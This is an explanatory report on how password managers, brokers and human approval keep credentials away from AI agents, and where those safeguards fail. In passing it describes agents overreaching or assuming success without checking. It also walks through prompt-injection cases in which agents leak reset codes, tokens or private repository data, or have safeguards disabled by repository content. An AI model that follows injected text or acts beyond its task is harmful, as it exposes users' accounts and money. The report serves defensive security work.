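# Keeping Passwords Away from AI Agents and Asking People to Confirm Their Actions: How the Safeguards Work and Where They Fail

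## What an agent needs in order to sign in, and who might misuse it

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by taking actions in a browser, a terminal or other software. Many of the tasks people would give an agent, such as changing a booking or reading last month's sales figures, require a login. The agent therefore needs a way to use a credential, which is anything that proves identity to a service, such as a password. One safeguard is a vault, an encrypted store such as a password manager, which supplies the credential without showing it to the model. A second is a check that a person is at the device and approves.

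Suppose a traveller asks an agent to move her Thursday flight to Friday and pay the difference in fare. The agent signs in to her email to find the booking reference, signs in to the airline's site, picks a new flight, pays by card and looks for the confirmation. This takes two logins, one payment and about twenty-five clicks on menus, date pickers and "continue" buttons. Most of those clicks involve no credential, because they happen in accounts the agent has already signed in to.

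### How the agent works through a page

The model inside the agent controls the browser only through surrounding software. *WebFovea* (2026), which describes an agent for live websites, calls this software the harness. It carries the model's decisions to the page and the page's reactions back. In the cycle described in Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, a guide for developers who build on the company's model Claude, the developer's application sends Claude the task, and Claude replies with one or more actions, such as opening an address or clicking a link. The application performs them in order and returns the results, and the cycle repeats until Claude answers in plain text. OpenAI's *Computer use* guide describes the same loop, with a new screenshot after each batch of actions. Because one reply can include several actions (click the search box, type, press Enter), twenty-five clicks may take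 far fewer than twenty-five rounds.

The results are mostly copies of the page, in the form of visible text, a screenshot, or the accessibility tree (an outline of links, buttons and fields that browsers produce for screen readers). *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes a design in which the model receives a new outline after every interaction.

These copies pile up. The sample program in Anthropic's *Computer use tool* appends each result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation with the next request. That growing text is the model's context, and the model picks its next action using only this context and its training. The context includes the traveller's instruction, the airline's fare table, any advertisements beside it, and the body of every email the agent opened while looking for the booking reference. If a password appears in the instruction or on a captured page,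 it also stays in the context for every later step unless the developer removes it.

### What a leaked credential is worth

The US standards agency NIST describes logging in as proving that you have a secret. For an agent, the important question is who else could log in if a copy of that secret leaked.

| Credential | What it is | Who can use a leaked copy |
|---|---|---|
| Password | A secret that the user chose and the site checks | Anyone, from any machine, until the user changes it, unless the site also demands a second proof |
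| One-time code | A short number from an app, a text message or an email | Anyone, but only once and within seconds or minutes |
| API key | A long string that lets a program call a service | Anyone, from any machine, until the owner revokes it; usually there is no second proof |
| Access token | A string that a service issues so that an application can act for a user | Anyone, within the permissions attached to it, until it expires |
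| Session cookie | A value that the site leaves in the browser after login | Anyone who loads it into another browser, until the session ends |
| Passkey | A private key that signs a fresh challenge from one site | Nobody, if only a signature leaks; someone who obtains the private key can sign in |

Everything in the table except the passkey is, in its usual form, a bearer secret, which means it works for anyone who has it, from any machine. A card number is similar, since anyone who copies it can try to spend with it. OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes, announces a wallet that pays with a substitute credential, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card details.

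Passkeys avoid the problem because the device keeps the key and sends the site a signature. As *Agent Authenticator* (2026) explains, the browser, not the user, supplies the site's address, so a passkey made for the airline won't work on a lookalike page.

After login, the site stops asking for the password or passkey. It relies instead on possession of the session cookie, which holds what NIST calls a session secret, issued by the site at login. A login with the strongest passkey can therefore end in the same kind of cookie as a login with a weak password. If the airline emails a one-time code, an agent with the traveller's inbox open can read it, so the code proves only that the agent has access to the mailbox.

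Some agents don't need to sign in. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents by where their browser runs. An agent that runs as an extension in the user's own browser inherits every signed-in session there, so it can act in those accounts without entering a credential again. An agent that opens a clean browser on the user's machine starts signed out but can still reach local files. A remote agent on the provider's computers can't reach the user's sessions or local files, but some remote agents keep their own logins from one task to the next.

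### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text in a web page, email or file that an agent reads and wrongly follows as an instruction. It works because the user's request and the stranger's text arrive in the same context. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers fixed the underlying flaw in that case with queries that set in advance which part is command and which part is data. A language model doesn't separate the two. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and David C doubts that anyone will ever fix this completely.

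Anthropic trains Claude to resist injected instructions and runs classifiers over what the browser returns, but it still warns that Claude sometimes follows page text that conflicts with the user's wishes. OpenAI advises developers that only direct instructions from the user count as permission. This is the right rule, but if a developer applies it by writing it into the prompt, as OpenAI's sample wording suggests, it becomes one more piece of text in the context and competes with the text it is supposed to govern.

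The damage depends on what the agent can reach. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page for a product the company has since withdrawn, describes a user who wants a restaurant for a group dinner and lets the agent consult a calendar and recent emails. A malicious comment on a web page could steer the agent into taking a password-reset code from the mailbox and passing it to an outside site. The agent could read a stranger's comment and use the mailbox with no barrier between the two. The traveller faces the same danger, because she opened her inbox to the agent for a booking reference, but it probably also receives the reset messages for most of her other accounts.

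Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write in a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to tell the user's authority from its own.

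Hardy's diagnosis applies well to agents. The compiler's code was correct when it was written, and became dangerous when someone granted it the extra permission. An agent that reads hostile web pages with no accounts open can be fooled as easily as any other agent, but it can give away much less. Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both names a file and grants permission to write to it. With capabilities, the compiler would have written debugging output with only the user's authority.

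David C argues that this kind of fix does not fully work for language models, because they are "inherently confusable", and that designers should limit what a fooled agent can do. The article cites a rule of thumb that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. Applied literally, this rule would stop the flight task as soon as the agent opened a marketing email. Real designs need a looser rule, and the remaining risk comes from that compromise.

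### The two older choices

Until recently, when an agent reached a login page, its user had to either give it the password or stop and do the task themselves (Cohen and Culea, 2026, *1Password for Claude*). Cohen and Culea work for a company that sells a third option, but The Next Web's *1Password lets Claude log you into websites without ever seeing your passwords* describes the same dilemma, and the AI companies' own documentation supports their account.

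Handing over the password is the simpler choice. Anthropic tells developers whose agent must log in to put the username and password in the prompt, and warns in the same passage that logged-in use raises the risk from prompt injection. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, trace where a secret goes after that. It can end up in the conversation history, execution logs, memory stores, code the model generates and error messages. These are systems built to keep and retrieve things, which is the opposite of what a secret needs. The flight task may last ten minutes, while the email password remains usable from any machine until the traveller changes it, and she has no practical way to find all the copies. (Kenney and colleagues were testing their own company's vault, though this part of their argument doesn't depend on how good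 the product is.)

Users can keep a password out of the model's context by typing it themselves. The now-withdrawn ChatGPT agent paused at a login and gave the user control of its remote browser, and OpenAI took no screenshots while the user was in control. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says that the agent's successor could find flights at launch but could not sign in or pay, and that a task needing either would stop. By August 2026, OpenAI had added a secure form that sends what the user types directly to the remote browser without exposing it to the model.

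This arrangement interrupts the user. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that its reviewer could not get the feature to work in Safari on a Mac, found that some sites' security measures blocked the login, and sometimes had to take over a frozen browser window. The feature worked better on an iPhone, though one site required several rounds of a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that tells people from bots. Even when everything works, the traveller has to be available for both logins and the payment, which removes much of the point of delegating.

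Typing the password also protects the account less than it seems to. The model never saw the reviewer's password, but the remote browser kept the session cookies, so the reviewer stayed logged in, on the phone and then on the Mac, and the agent could still use the account.

### Who might misuse the access

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts attackers by what they can access during an attack: outsiders can only alter material the agent may read, others can write into the agent's input, and insiders have access to its memory or model. The easiest attacks on an agent that signs in to websites come from outsiders.

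The weakest attacker can only write text that the agent will read. Shapira and colleagues assume an attacker who can post a review, place an advertisement or send an email, but cannot run code on the user's machine or see the agent's reasoning.

A hostile website can do more, because it controls the whole page, including the login form and the scripts behind it. It may imitate the airline's site and collect any passwords entered there. *LoginTrap* (2026) cites earlier studies in which page scripts could read passwords that a password manager had filled in. It also describes a problem specific to agents, which must judge whether a task requires a login at all before deciding where to enter a password. A person who only wants to compare fares would find a sudden login page odd, but an agent may treat it as the next step.

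Malicious code on the user's own machine is harder to defend against. *Agent Authenticator* lists a 2025 incident in which tampered versions of Nx, a tool for software developers, collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 machines, partly by using AI tools already installed there to search for secrets. The password-manager company 1Password acknowledges that an attacker who can run code as the user or as administrator can interfere with the protections in its Claude integration.

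An agent can also make mistakes with no adversary involved. Kenney and colleagues list ordinary model error, alongside injection, as a possible trigger for disclosure or misuse. Anthropic notes that Claude sometimes proceeds as if an action had succeeded without checking, and *WebFovea* deals with the separate case where the model chooses correctly but the click lands in the wrong place. The traveller's agent might pay twice because the confirmation page was slow to load. It might also overreach by going beyond the task, such as paying for seat selection she never asked for.

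### Five points where a safeguard can act

Between the stored secret and the finished rebooking there are five places to put a control.

1. Storage is where the credential sits before anyone asks for it. Encryption here protects against someone who copies the file, and much less against code that runs while the vault is unlocked.
2. At the request, the agent asks to use a credential for a named site. The vault can verify which program is asking. The reason that the agent gives is another matter: the model wrote it, possibly under the influence of a page it had just read.
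3. Approval brings in the person, who sees an approval prompt and allows or refuses, often with a presence check such as a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN.
4. Filling puts the credential into the page. Software can compare the page's address with the one on record, so that an imitation of the airline's site receives nothing, and can keep the secret out of the agent's screenshots. The genuine site still receives the password, along with any script running on it.
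5. Actions after login are everything the agent does in the signed-in session.

Password-manager integrations concentrate on the steps up to and including filling in the credential. 1Password states that its guarantees cover the storage, approval, delivery and filling of credentials, but not the agent's behaviour once a session exists. Kenney and colleagues likewise point out that an agent that holds no secret can still carry out a destructive operation that its access permits. In the flight example, credential controls cover two logins and perhaps the card. They don't cover the contents of the inbox, the button that cancels the old ticket or any card the airline already has on file.

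## How a password manager signs an agent in without showing it the password

Password managers have filled in login forms for people for years. Doing this for an agent is harder because the agent reads the page where the password will go, and a hostile page may have influenced what the agent asks for. 1Password for Claude, released in July 2026, tries to address both problems, and 1Password has described it in enough detail to follow a single login from start to finish.

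Signing in involves four programs, all on the user's Mac. 1Password's desktop app opens the vault and shows the approval prompts, and its browser extension fills in forms. The user sets the task in Anthropic's Claude desktop app, and Claude reads and clicks on web pages through Anthropic's browser extension. Suppose the traveller from the flight example has installed all four, and Claude has just reached the airline's login page.

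### From the vault to the airline's form

The traveller has already paired the two desktop apps, which she only needs to do once for each 1Password account. During pairing, 1Password uses the operating system's code-signing checks to identify the program making the request. The program must have a valid signature, its identity must be on 1Password's list of trusted partners, and it must come from Anthropic's verified Apple developer team. Malware that calls itself Claude fails these checks. The traveller then sees a prompt that names the app and the account, and she confirms with Touch ID or her account password, as 1Password's setup guide explains. Pairing doesn't release any passwords, so the airline password is still encrypted in the vault.

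When Claude starts a new agent session, its desktop app declares an identifier for the session, and 1Password issues cryptographic keys for that session alone. Every later request must include proof that the sender holds those keys. This prevents another browser extension from posing as Claude, and prevents one session from seeing the logins that the user approved for another. 1Password likens the scheme to OIDC, the protocol behind many "Sign in with Google" buttons, in which a service accepts an identity because a party it trusts has vouched for it. Here the Claude app vouches for its sessions, and 1Password, which has checked the app, relies on it to identify them accurately.

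At the login page, Claude sends a request that describes what it is trying to do and can include a short reason. 1Password treats every field as an untrusted claim. It uses the request to search the vault for matching logins, but the password stays in the vault at this point. It displays the wording as plain text so that nobody can format a request to look like part of 1Password's interface. A false reason may still mislead the person who reads it, but it can't release a password by itself.

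The approval prompt appears in the 1Password desktop app, outside the web page, with the matching login already selected. The traveller can choose a different login, add others or refuse. If she approves with her fingerprint, 1Password releases only the items she selected, and only to that session. A later section examines what the fingerprint proves.

Accounts differ on how often this prompt appears. 1Password's security documentation says that the next request starts with another prompt, and Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* describes a prompt each time Claude needs a login. ITPro's *1Password teams up with Anthropic to give Claude access to your credentials* reports that Claude can work across several sites in one task without a prompt at each step. Both can be true, since the traveller could add her email login when she approves the airline's. An approved login also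 seems to stay usable until the session ends, because 1Password keeps a copy ready.

That copy is in the browser extension. After the approval, the desktop app sends the login to the extension through a relay on the same Mac. The app and the extension verify each other and encrypt all their messages using a protocol built on Noise, a public framework for designing encrypted channels, so the relay can't read or change what it passes on. The other connections don't carry secrets. The two desktop apps exchange pairing and session messages, and the two extensions exchange requests, item details and statuses. The password doesn't pass through either company's servers.

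The extension keeps the login encrypted in memory and never writes it to disk. It destroys the copy when Claude signals that the task is complete, when the browser closes, or after nine hours, whichever comes first. If a session goes wrong and Claude never sends that signal, the login could stay available for the full nine hours unless someone closes the browser. 1Password also records each grant in the account's usage history, so the traveller can check afterwards which logins she released.

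### Matching the website

Before filling anything, the extension compares the page's address with the websites saved for the login, and it fills nothing if they don't match. This is the strongest protection against fake login pages in the sequence because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. Even if Claude mistakes an imitation for the real airline's site and the traveller approves the request in a hurry, the extension won't fill the airline's password into a page at another address.

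The same rule covers frames, which are areas of a page that load content from somewhere else. The Claude integration uses 1Password's ordinary autofill, which, according to 1Password's documentation, won't fill a login into a frame whose origin (roughly, its site address) doesn't match the saved one. Autofill also uses several checks to avoid filling login details into fields the user can't see. 1Password accepts that these rules sometimes stop a legitimate form from working.

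Matching depends on the saved address being correct. When 1Password doesn't suggest the right login, its setup guide tells users to check that the saved address exactly matches the sign-in page, and to edit it if it doesn't. This is sensible if the airline has moved its login page but wrong if Claude has followed a link to a fake one, so the user has to know which has happened before making the edit. 1Password also warns that a malicious subdomain (a page under the genuine site's name that an attacker controls) or a compromised part of a real site could still obtain a credential.

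### The moment when the password is in the page

A web form can't accept an encrypted password, so the real one has to be in the page for a short time. Claude would normally be able to read it there, so Claude stops reading and tracking the page, which 1Password calls sleeping, until 1Password reports a result.

During the pause, 1Password fills in the username and password, and a one-time code if the vault generates one for that site. It then submits the form and checks that the submission went through. If it did, the password has gone to the airline and is no longer in the form. If it failed, 1Password clears every field it filled before telling Claude about the failure. Otherwise, Claude would resume on a page that still contained the password. Submission could easily fail in practice. 1Password acknowledges that automatic submission sometimes doesn't work properly in ordinary use because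 websites follow no consistent standard for building forms.

The pause depends on Anthropic's software to carry it out. An extension with permission to run scripts on a page can generally read the page's fields, and 1Password's extension doesn't control Anthropic's. Relying on the pause seems reasonable while Claude's software works as designed. The agent can't decide to skip the pause if the surrounding program enforces it, and a prompt injection that fools the model doesn't automatically change that program.

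Claude can list the approved logins and see each one's vault item title, username or email address, and saved websites, which is enough to choose between a work account and a personal one. 1Password compares this to what its ordinary autofill suggestions show on a page. The other replies Claude receives report success or failure. The username enters the model's context, so anyone who later extracts that context could learn which email address the traveller uses with the airline, but couldn't sign in with it.

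Anthropic describes the product as a beta for paying customers on macOS, and it is off by default for organisations on Team and Enterprise plans. It handles passwords and one-time codes but not card numbers, so in the flight example it covers the two logins but not the payment. It may not work on sites where the user signs in through Google or a similar service. It also doesn't support passkeys, which resist lookalike pages well. A traveller who uses a passkey for her airline account would have to sign in herself or keep a password, which is weaker, for Claude to use.

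### Why the extension hides its own buttons

These safeguards would achieve little if Claude could use the vault just by clicking in the browser. The 1Password extension normally adds controls to web pages, such as a list of suggested logins beside the password field and an offer to save a new password, and a click is often enough to use them. An agent that controls the browser can click them too, so a malicious page could steer it into filling in a login without 1Password asking the user for approval.

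Agentic Mode closes this route. When an agent takes control of a tab, the extension removes its suggestions, save prompts and notifications from the page, so the agent can use 1Password only through the request and approval sequence. (A later section describes the takeover of a vault through Comet, Perplexity's AI browser.) This is a blunt measure, but it means 1Password doesn't have to tell an agent's clicks from a person's. That would be difficult, because agents' clicks are supposed to work on websites exactly as people's do.

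The mode comes on automatically, even for people who have never set up the Claude integration. Cohen and Culea say that it also supports other compatible agents. Compatibility matters because the extension has to detect that an agent is in control before it can hide anything. Presumably, an agent it doesn't detect would still see the usual buttons.

Agentic Mode also inconveniences the user. According to the security documentation, it applies only to the tab that the agent controls. But according to the setup guide, users can't interact with the extension or use it to sign in to other websites while the mode is active, and they have to close Claude's tab group to regain access. This may annoy someone who hoped to do other work in the same browser while Claude rebooked the flight.

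### Agents that run in the cloud

Claude's integration keeps everything on one Mac, but a remote agent's browser runs on its provider's computers, so the password has to travel there. 1Password's first product for this, Secure Agentic Autofill, predates the Claude integration. Wang (2025) introduced it in *Closing the credential risk gap for AI agents using a browser*. It works with Browserbase, a company that runs browsers for AI agents, and a copy of the 1Password extension runs inside the remote browser. When the agent needs a login, 1Password finds the matching item and asks the user to approve its use. If she agrees, her device sends the login to the remote extension through an encrypted channel that also uses Noise.

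The agent still doesn't receive the password, but the password is briefly readable on a Browserbase machine when the extension fills it in. End-to-end encryption can't protect it from Browserbase, which controls that machine. Users of the Mac version have to trust their own computer, 1Password and Anthropic's software, and users of the cloud version also have to trust Browserbase. Wang says that a person must approve every request "by default", which is a slightly weaker commitment than 1Password makes for Claude, where it says there are no standing approvals. Secure Agentic Autofill opened in early access on 8 October 2025.

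On 22 October 2026 the company announced 1Password for Agents, a platform that extends the same idea to personal AI assistants from several companies. According to the announcement (1Password, 2026), each agent proves its identity with its own digital key when it reaches a login form. The user sees which login the agent is requesting and why, and approves or refuses on her own device. If she approves, 1Password fills in the form without sending the password to the agent.

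1Password's product page marks only Meta's Muse and SpaceXSI's Grok Bot as "rolling out" and offers a waiting list for other agents. *1Password's new solution mitigates the security risks of AI agent account access* (McNeal, 2026) also reports that Muse and Grok come first. Yet the announcement describes ChatGPT Work and dots, two OpenAI products, in the present tense, as if people could already use them with 1Password. Claude Duet, an Anthropic agent that works inside the tools teams already use, will come later; an Anthropic executive says in the announcement that 1Password will complete its logins "soon". Other partners still working on integrations include Perplexity and Browserbase.

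According to the product page, how often users have to approve access "may vary by integration". Someone who expects a prompt in every new session after reading about 1Password for Claude should check whether Muse or Grok Bot works the same way.

### How other products handle the same login

No other major password manager yet has an obvious equivalent. Bitwarden has come closest, with a toolkit called the Agent Access SDK. Bitwarden's *Stop giving AI agents the keys to everything* describes a familiar first step, in which the agent sends an encrypted request for one credential and the user approves it, for now by typing at a command line. But the toolkit then starts a program on the agent's behalf and passes it the credential as an environment variable, which is a named value that a program receives from whatever launched it. Bitwarden says that this never exposes the credential in plaintext.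 That is true while the credential is in transit, but the program has to be able to read the value to use it. If the agent wrote that program, or can see what it prints, one careless line of code may be enough to put the secret into the model's context. Bitwarden calls the toolkit a very early alpha and advises testers to use sample data. It plans a browser extension and its own link to Browserbase.

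Dashlane, by contrast, says in a post on AI browsers that it doesn't let agents operate the vault on their own, and that logins, autofill and approvals stay with the user. Its staff tested the Dashlane extension in three AI browsers, and had Comet's assistant work through tasks such as booking plane tickets while Dashlane handled the login. Dashlane points out that browsers isolate an extension's data from web pages, so an agent that works at the level of the page can't extract the vault. This is a good argument about the vault, but it doesn't address what happens to a password after autofill has put it into the page, and the post doesn't mention anything like 1Password's pause. Dashlane says elsewhere that it is building a way for businesses to delegate access to agents.

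Keeper Security (2026) announced Agent Kit, which connects Keeper's secrets manager to coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor so that developers don't have to paste credentials into a chat. Agent Kit belongs with the API keys discussed in the next section. For websites, Keeper has its ordinary autofill, which works only on sites already in the vault, according to Keeper Security's *KeeperFill*.

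Google, unusually, makes the browser, the password manager and the agent. Chrome's "auto browse" feature lets Gemini, Google's model, carry out tasks on the web. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, says that the agent asks the user before Chrome signs in with a saved password, and that the model has no direct access to stored passwords. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* describes a settings page that lists the sites where the user has allowed automatic sign-in, which stay on the list until the user deletes them. An injected instruction could therefore presumably make Gemini sign in to any listed site without asking the user again, although Chrome has other checks on which sites the agent may visit.

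In Google's defence, a fresh prompt for each login would add less protection in Chrome than it seems to, because auto browse inherits the user's signed-in sessions, as extension agents do, and many people stay signed in to their email for months. Google's personal agent, Gemini Spark, can also use saved passwords through the user's own Chrome. According to Digital Trends' *Gemini Spark can now use Chrome logins and saved passwords*, this feature is initially limited to the United States. When Spark works in a remote browser, it stops at a login page until the user takes over.

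OpenAI's own products have mostly had users type their passwords themselves. In ChatGPT Work's cloud browser, users do this in the secure login form described earlier, and the integration with 1Password would let them approve the login instead. OpenAI has also tried limiting what the agent can access. Its AI browser, Atlas, has a logged-out mode in which the agent ignores existing cookies and doesn't log in to any of the user's accounts without specific approval. This mode works well for comparing prices, but it doesn't help the traveller, whose booking is behind a login.

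| Product | What happens at a login page | When the user approves | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1Password for Claude | 1Password fills in the password and one-time code on the user's Mac | At each request; approval ends with the session | Beta, macOS only |
| Secure Agentic Autofill | 1Password fills in the login in a browser on Browserbase's computers | At each request, by default | Early access since October 2025 |
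| 1Password for Agents | 1Password fills in the login for assistants from several companies | Varies by assistant | Muse and Grok Bot rolling out from October 2026; others announced |
| Bitwarden Agent Access SDK | No form filling yet; a program started for the agent receives the credential | At each request, on the command line | Early alpha |
| Dashlane | The user controls autofill; the agent can't operate the vault | The user acts each time | Existing product; delegation to agents in development |
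| Keeper | Ordinary autofill on saved sites; Agent Kit serves coding agents | The user starts autofill | Existing product |
| Google Password Manager in Chrome | Chrome signs in with a saved password | Before sign-in; permission for a site can persist | Gradual release |
| ChatGPT Work cloud browser | The user types the login into a secure form | The user acts at the login | Available; 1Password integration announced |

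The table leaves out a difference that may matter more than any of its columns. 1Password explains how it keeps a filled password away from the agent during the seconds when the page contains it. Google says that it doesn't share passwords with Gemini, but neither Parker nor the help page explains what Gemini can read during those seconds. Chrome may well handle this properly, but outsiders have less information with which to judge it.

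### What can still go wrong on the user's side

1Password lists several risks that it accepts, including the malicious code on the user's own machine described earlier. Such code threatens any password manager, with or without agents.

An attacker who took over the Claude app could send requests of their own, because 1Password checks the app's code signature at pairing and from then on relies on the app to report its sessions accurately. 1Password says each release would still need the user's approval, in a prompt that names the requesting app, but this prompt would correctly name Claude. If the request arrived while the traveller was waiting for Claude to sign in somewhere, only the name of the login could make her suspicious, since the attacker would have written the reason. She would probably notice a request for her bank login in the middle of a flight change, but she would be much less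 likely to notice a second request for her email.

1Password's discussion of this risk goes no further than the approval prompt, but the pause can also fail. If Claude's browser extension were compromised too, it could keep reading while 1Password filled in the form. The attacker would then get the password even though the traveller had approved an ordinary login to the airline at the right address. The website match wouldn't prevent this, because the page is genuine.

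### Scripts that can read a filled password

Web pages run scripts from many sources, including advertising trackers and shared code libraries, and any of them can read a password once autofill has entered it on the page. This can happen without anyone compromising Claude or the Mac. 1Password lists this among its accepted risks and says, fairly, that it is inherent to signing in, whether a person or an agent starts the login. In its general autofill documentation, the company says more bluntly that after a fill, "the responsibility of that item's security transfers to you". The traveller who approves from a desktop prompt may not have the page in view, whereas a person who fills in a form by hand can at least look at the page first.

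*Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* (Gautam, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) collects evidence that this happens on real sites. It cites a study of 100,000 popular websites that found trackers sending passwords away on at least 2 to 3% of the pages examined, often, it seems, only because the trackers collect everything they can. It also cites a 2024 attack on a popular code library that put malicious code into more than 100,000 websites. Browser extensions add to the risk. Of 101,414 extensions that Gautam and colleagues collected from Chrome's web store in 2022, 12,576 had permission to run scripts on any page and 4,169 could read the contents of any request the browser sent. Few of these are likely to be malicious, but an attacker could exploit any of them by compromising its developer.

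Their remedy is to keep the password out of the page altogether. It builds on an idea that two earlier researchers, Stock and Johns, published about a decade before, and works like this:

1. The password manager fills the form with a random string instead of the password, and remembers which page and field it used.
2. The form goes through as usual. Scripts on the page, and other extensions that inspect the outgoing request, see only the random string.
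3. The password manager examines the request. It must use a secure connection and go to the site saved with the login, and the random string must be in the field where the password manager put it. The form also mustn't be inside a frame, and the string mustn't be in the web address.
4. Just before the request leaves the computer, the browser repeats the most important of these checks for itself and swaps in the real password.

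The website receives an ordinary login and doesn't have to handle it differently. The checks in the third step matter because sending the real password to the wrong page could expose it, even on the same site. Some pages display text that a visitor has just submitted, so a script there could read the password from the reply. Gautam and colleagues therefore recommend that password managers store the exact address where each login form sends its data, as well as the site.

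The researchers built the design into Firefox and the Bitwarden password manager, then tried and failed to steal passwords from it with their own scripts and extensions. To test whether it works with real websites, they submitted credentials on 573 login pages from a list of the 1,000 most popular sites, using both ordinary Firefox and their version, and compared the requests. The requests were identical on 554 pages (97%). The other 19 sites process the password with a script before sending it, for example by computing a hash (a scrambled fingerprint of the text), which can't work if the script only has the random string. Users would have to type the password themselves on those sites. The swap took about 0.44 seconds out of an average of 4.5, which hardly matters for something people do a few times a day.

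This design would protect passwords from agents as well as trackers. An agent could read the login page at any time and find only a random string that is useless anywhere else. A compromised Claude extension would therefore gain nothing by reading the page during the pause. The browser would enforce the protection, which currently depends on the agent's own software working as intended. A thief could still use the cookie that the site sets after login, just as before.

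A password manager can't introduce this on its own, because browsers let extensions read or cancel an outgoing request but not change its contents. The earlier version of the idea worked only in Firefox, which removed the necessary function soon afterwards. Gautam and colleagues say that developers have asked for such a function for a decade, and see little sign that browser makers will add it. They propose something narrower, a new stage in request handling where an extension may only replace one known string with one password bound for one site. This stage has to come after the last point where any other extension can read the request. The makers of the three main browser engines, which together account for at least 96% of browser use, would each have to build it.

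Manifest V3, a newer set of rules for extensions, no longer lets the browser pause a request to wait for an extension's answer. The password manager would have to give the browser the random string, the real password and the conditions for the swap in advance. Gautam and colleagues think this would work, but they prefer the original design, where the browser and the password manager both check the destination and one can catch the other's mistake.

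Passkeys are still partly exposed to this problem. Gautam and colleagues point to recent research in which malicious scripts and extensions on the user's side attacked FIDO2, the standard that passkeys use. Their second design creates a private channel through the browser between the website's server and the device that holds the key, so that the page and other extensions can't access what is sent. The design requires no change to the devices, but each website would have to add two or three lines of code to its server.

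## How brokers keep API keys and tokens away from agents

Password managers fill in login pages, but many agents don't use login pages. A coding agent that files a bug report or publishes a software package usually sends its request directly to the service's API, the interface the service provides for programs, and proves its identity with an API key or access token. The key or token has to be stored where the program sending the request can get it, and in most setups the agent can read it there too.

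### Where the keys are now

Developers usually keep keys in environment variables or in a project settings file, often named `.env`. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes how a key can leak from this file without an attacker. A developer asks an agent to connect a program to a service, and the agent opens the `.env` file to find the key's name. This also puts the live key in the model's context, and the agent may copy it into a configuration file, a test or a commit (a saved change to the code, which may become public). Programs that the agent starts normally inherit its environment variables, so a malicious script can read any keys stored there.

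The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, was meant to make such connections easier. An MCP server is a program that offers an agent a set of tools, such as "list the open issues", and calls the service's API to carry them out. The server needs the service's API key, but the model doesn't. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) found that the official servers for Google Maps, Postgres and GitLab took credentials from command-line arguments or environment variables. The credentials often come from the AI application's configuration file, which an agent that can open files on the same machine can presumably read.

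*Agent Authenticator* cites *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), a study by the security company Astrix. It found that 88% of open-source MCP servers need credentials and 53% rely on static API keys or personal access tokens, which rarely change. Only 8.5% use OAuth, a standard for issuing limited tokens. Of the servers that use API keys, 79% read them from environment variables.

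These numbers are rough. *Agent Authenticator* gives the sample as 5,205 servers, but Skverer collected 5,205 code repositories, about 30% of which did not contain a real server. A language model classified them from their README files, without looking at the code, and couldn't identify the credential type for 26.4% of servers. The main finding still holds, because static keys would be more common than OAuth even if every unidentified server used OAuth.

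GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* reports that the company detected 28.65 million new secrets, such as API keys, in public commits on the code-hosting site GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before. GitGuardian sells tools for finding such leaks. The number of commits grew by 43%, so leaks per commit fell slightly, but leaked secrets for AI services rose by 81%, to about 1.28 million. MCP configuration files contained 24,008 secrets, of which 2,117 still worked. More than 64% of the secrets that GitGuardian had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026 and could still be misused.

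### Five cases and what they had in common

*Agent Authenticator* collects five cases from 2025 and 2026. Most involve GitHub, where anyone can open an issue (a bug report or request) or a pull request (a proposed code change) on a public repository.

| Case | What happened | Missing boundary |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub MCP injection (2025) | An agent read a malicious issue in a public repository, then copied private data into a public pull request | One token covered every repository the user could reach |
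| Comment and Control (2026) | Text in pull requests and issues made several coding agents leak secrets through GitHub itself | The secrets were in the same environment as an agent reading strangers' text |
| Coding-agent exploits (2025–2026) | Content in repositories exposed tokens and got around the agents' safeguards | The safeguards ran inside the agent, where repository content could disable them |
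| Nx (2025) | Tampered versions of a developer tool collected 2,349 credentials | Any program on the machine could read keys stored on disk |
| Shai-Hulud (2025–2026) | A worm stole publishing tokens and used them to infect more packages | Long-lived tokens worked from any machine |

Some of these are demonstrations by researchers. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) used repositories set up for the demonstration. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that the security engineer Aonan Guan and two university researchers showed in Comment and Control that agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub were vulnerable. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reports later research in which flaws in the harnesses around coding agents exposed API keys and GitHub tokens.

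The Nx and Shai-Hulud attacks had real victims. The earlier figure of 1,079 machines for Nx matches the summary of GitGuardian's *The Nx "s1ngularity" Attack* (2025), but its body counts 1,079 public repositories in which the malware had posted stolen secrets. About half of the secrets still worked when GitGuardian checked them. The attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make 10,767 private repositories public, which exposed another 82,901 secrets. AI tools may have limited the damage slightly. The malware tried to use them on 366 systems to list files worth stealing, but only 95 of those systems produced a list, and GitGuardian suggests that many of the tools refused.

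*Agent Authenticator* identifies four kinds of failure behind these cases:

- Ambient bearer secrets are ones that the agent, its subprocesses and any other program on the machine can read. Nx and Shai-Hulud both depended on them.
- Controls inside the agent can fail along with the agent. After Comment and Control, Google added more instructions to its agent's prompt and Anthropic blocked one command. Guan told SecurityWeek that neither change dealt with the underlying problem.
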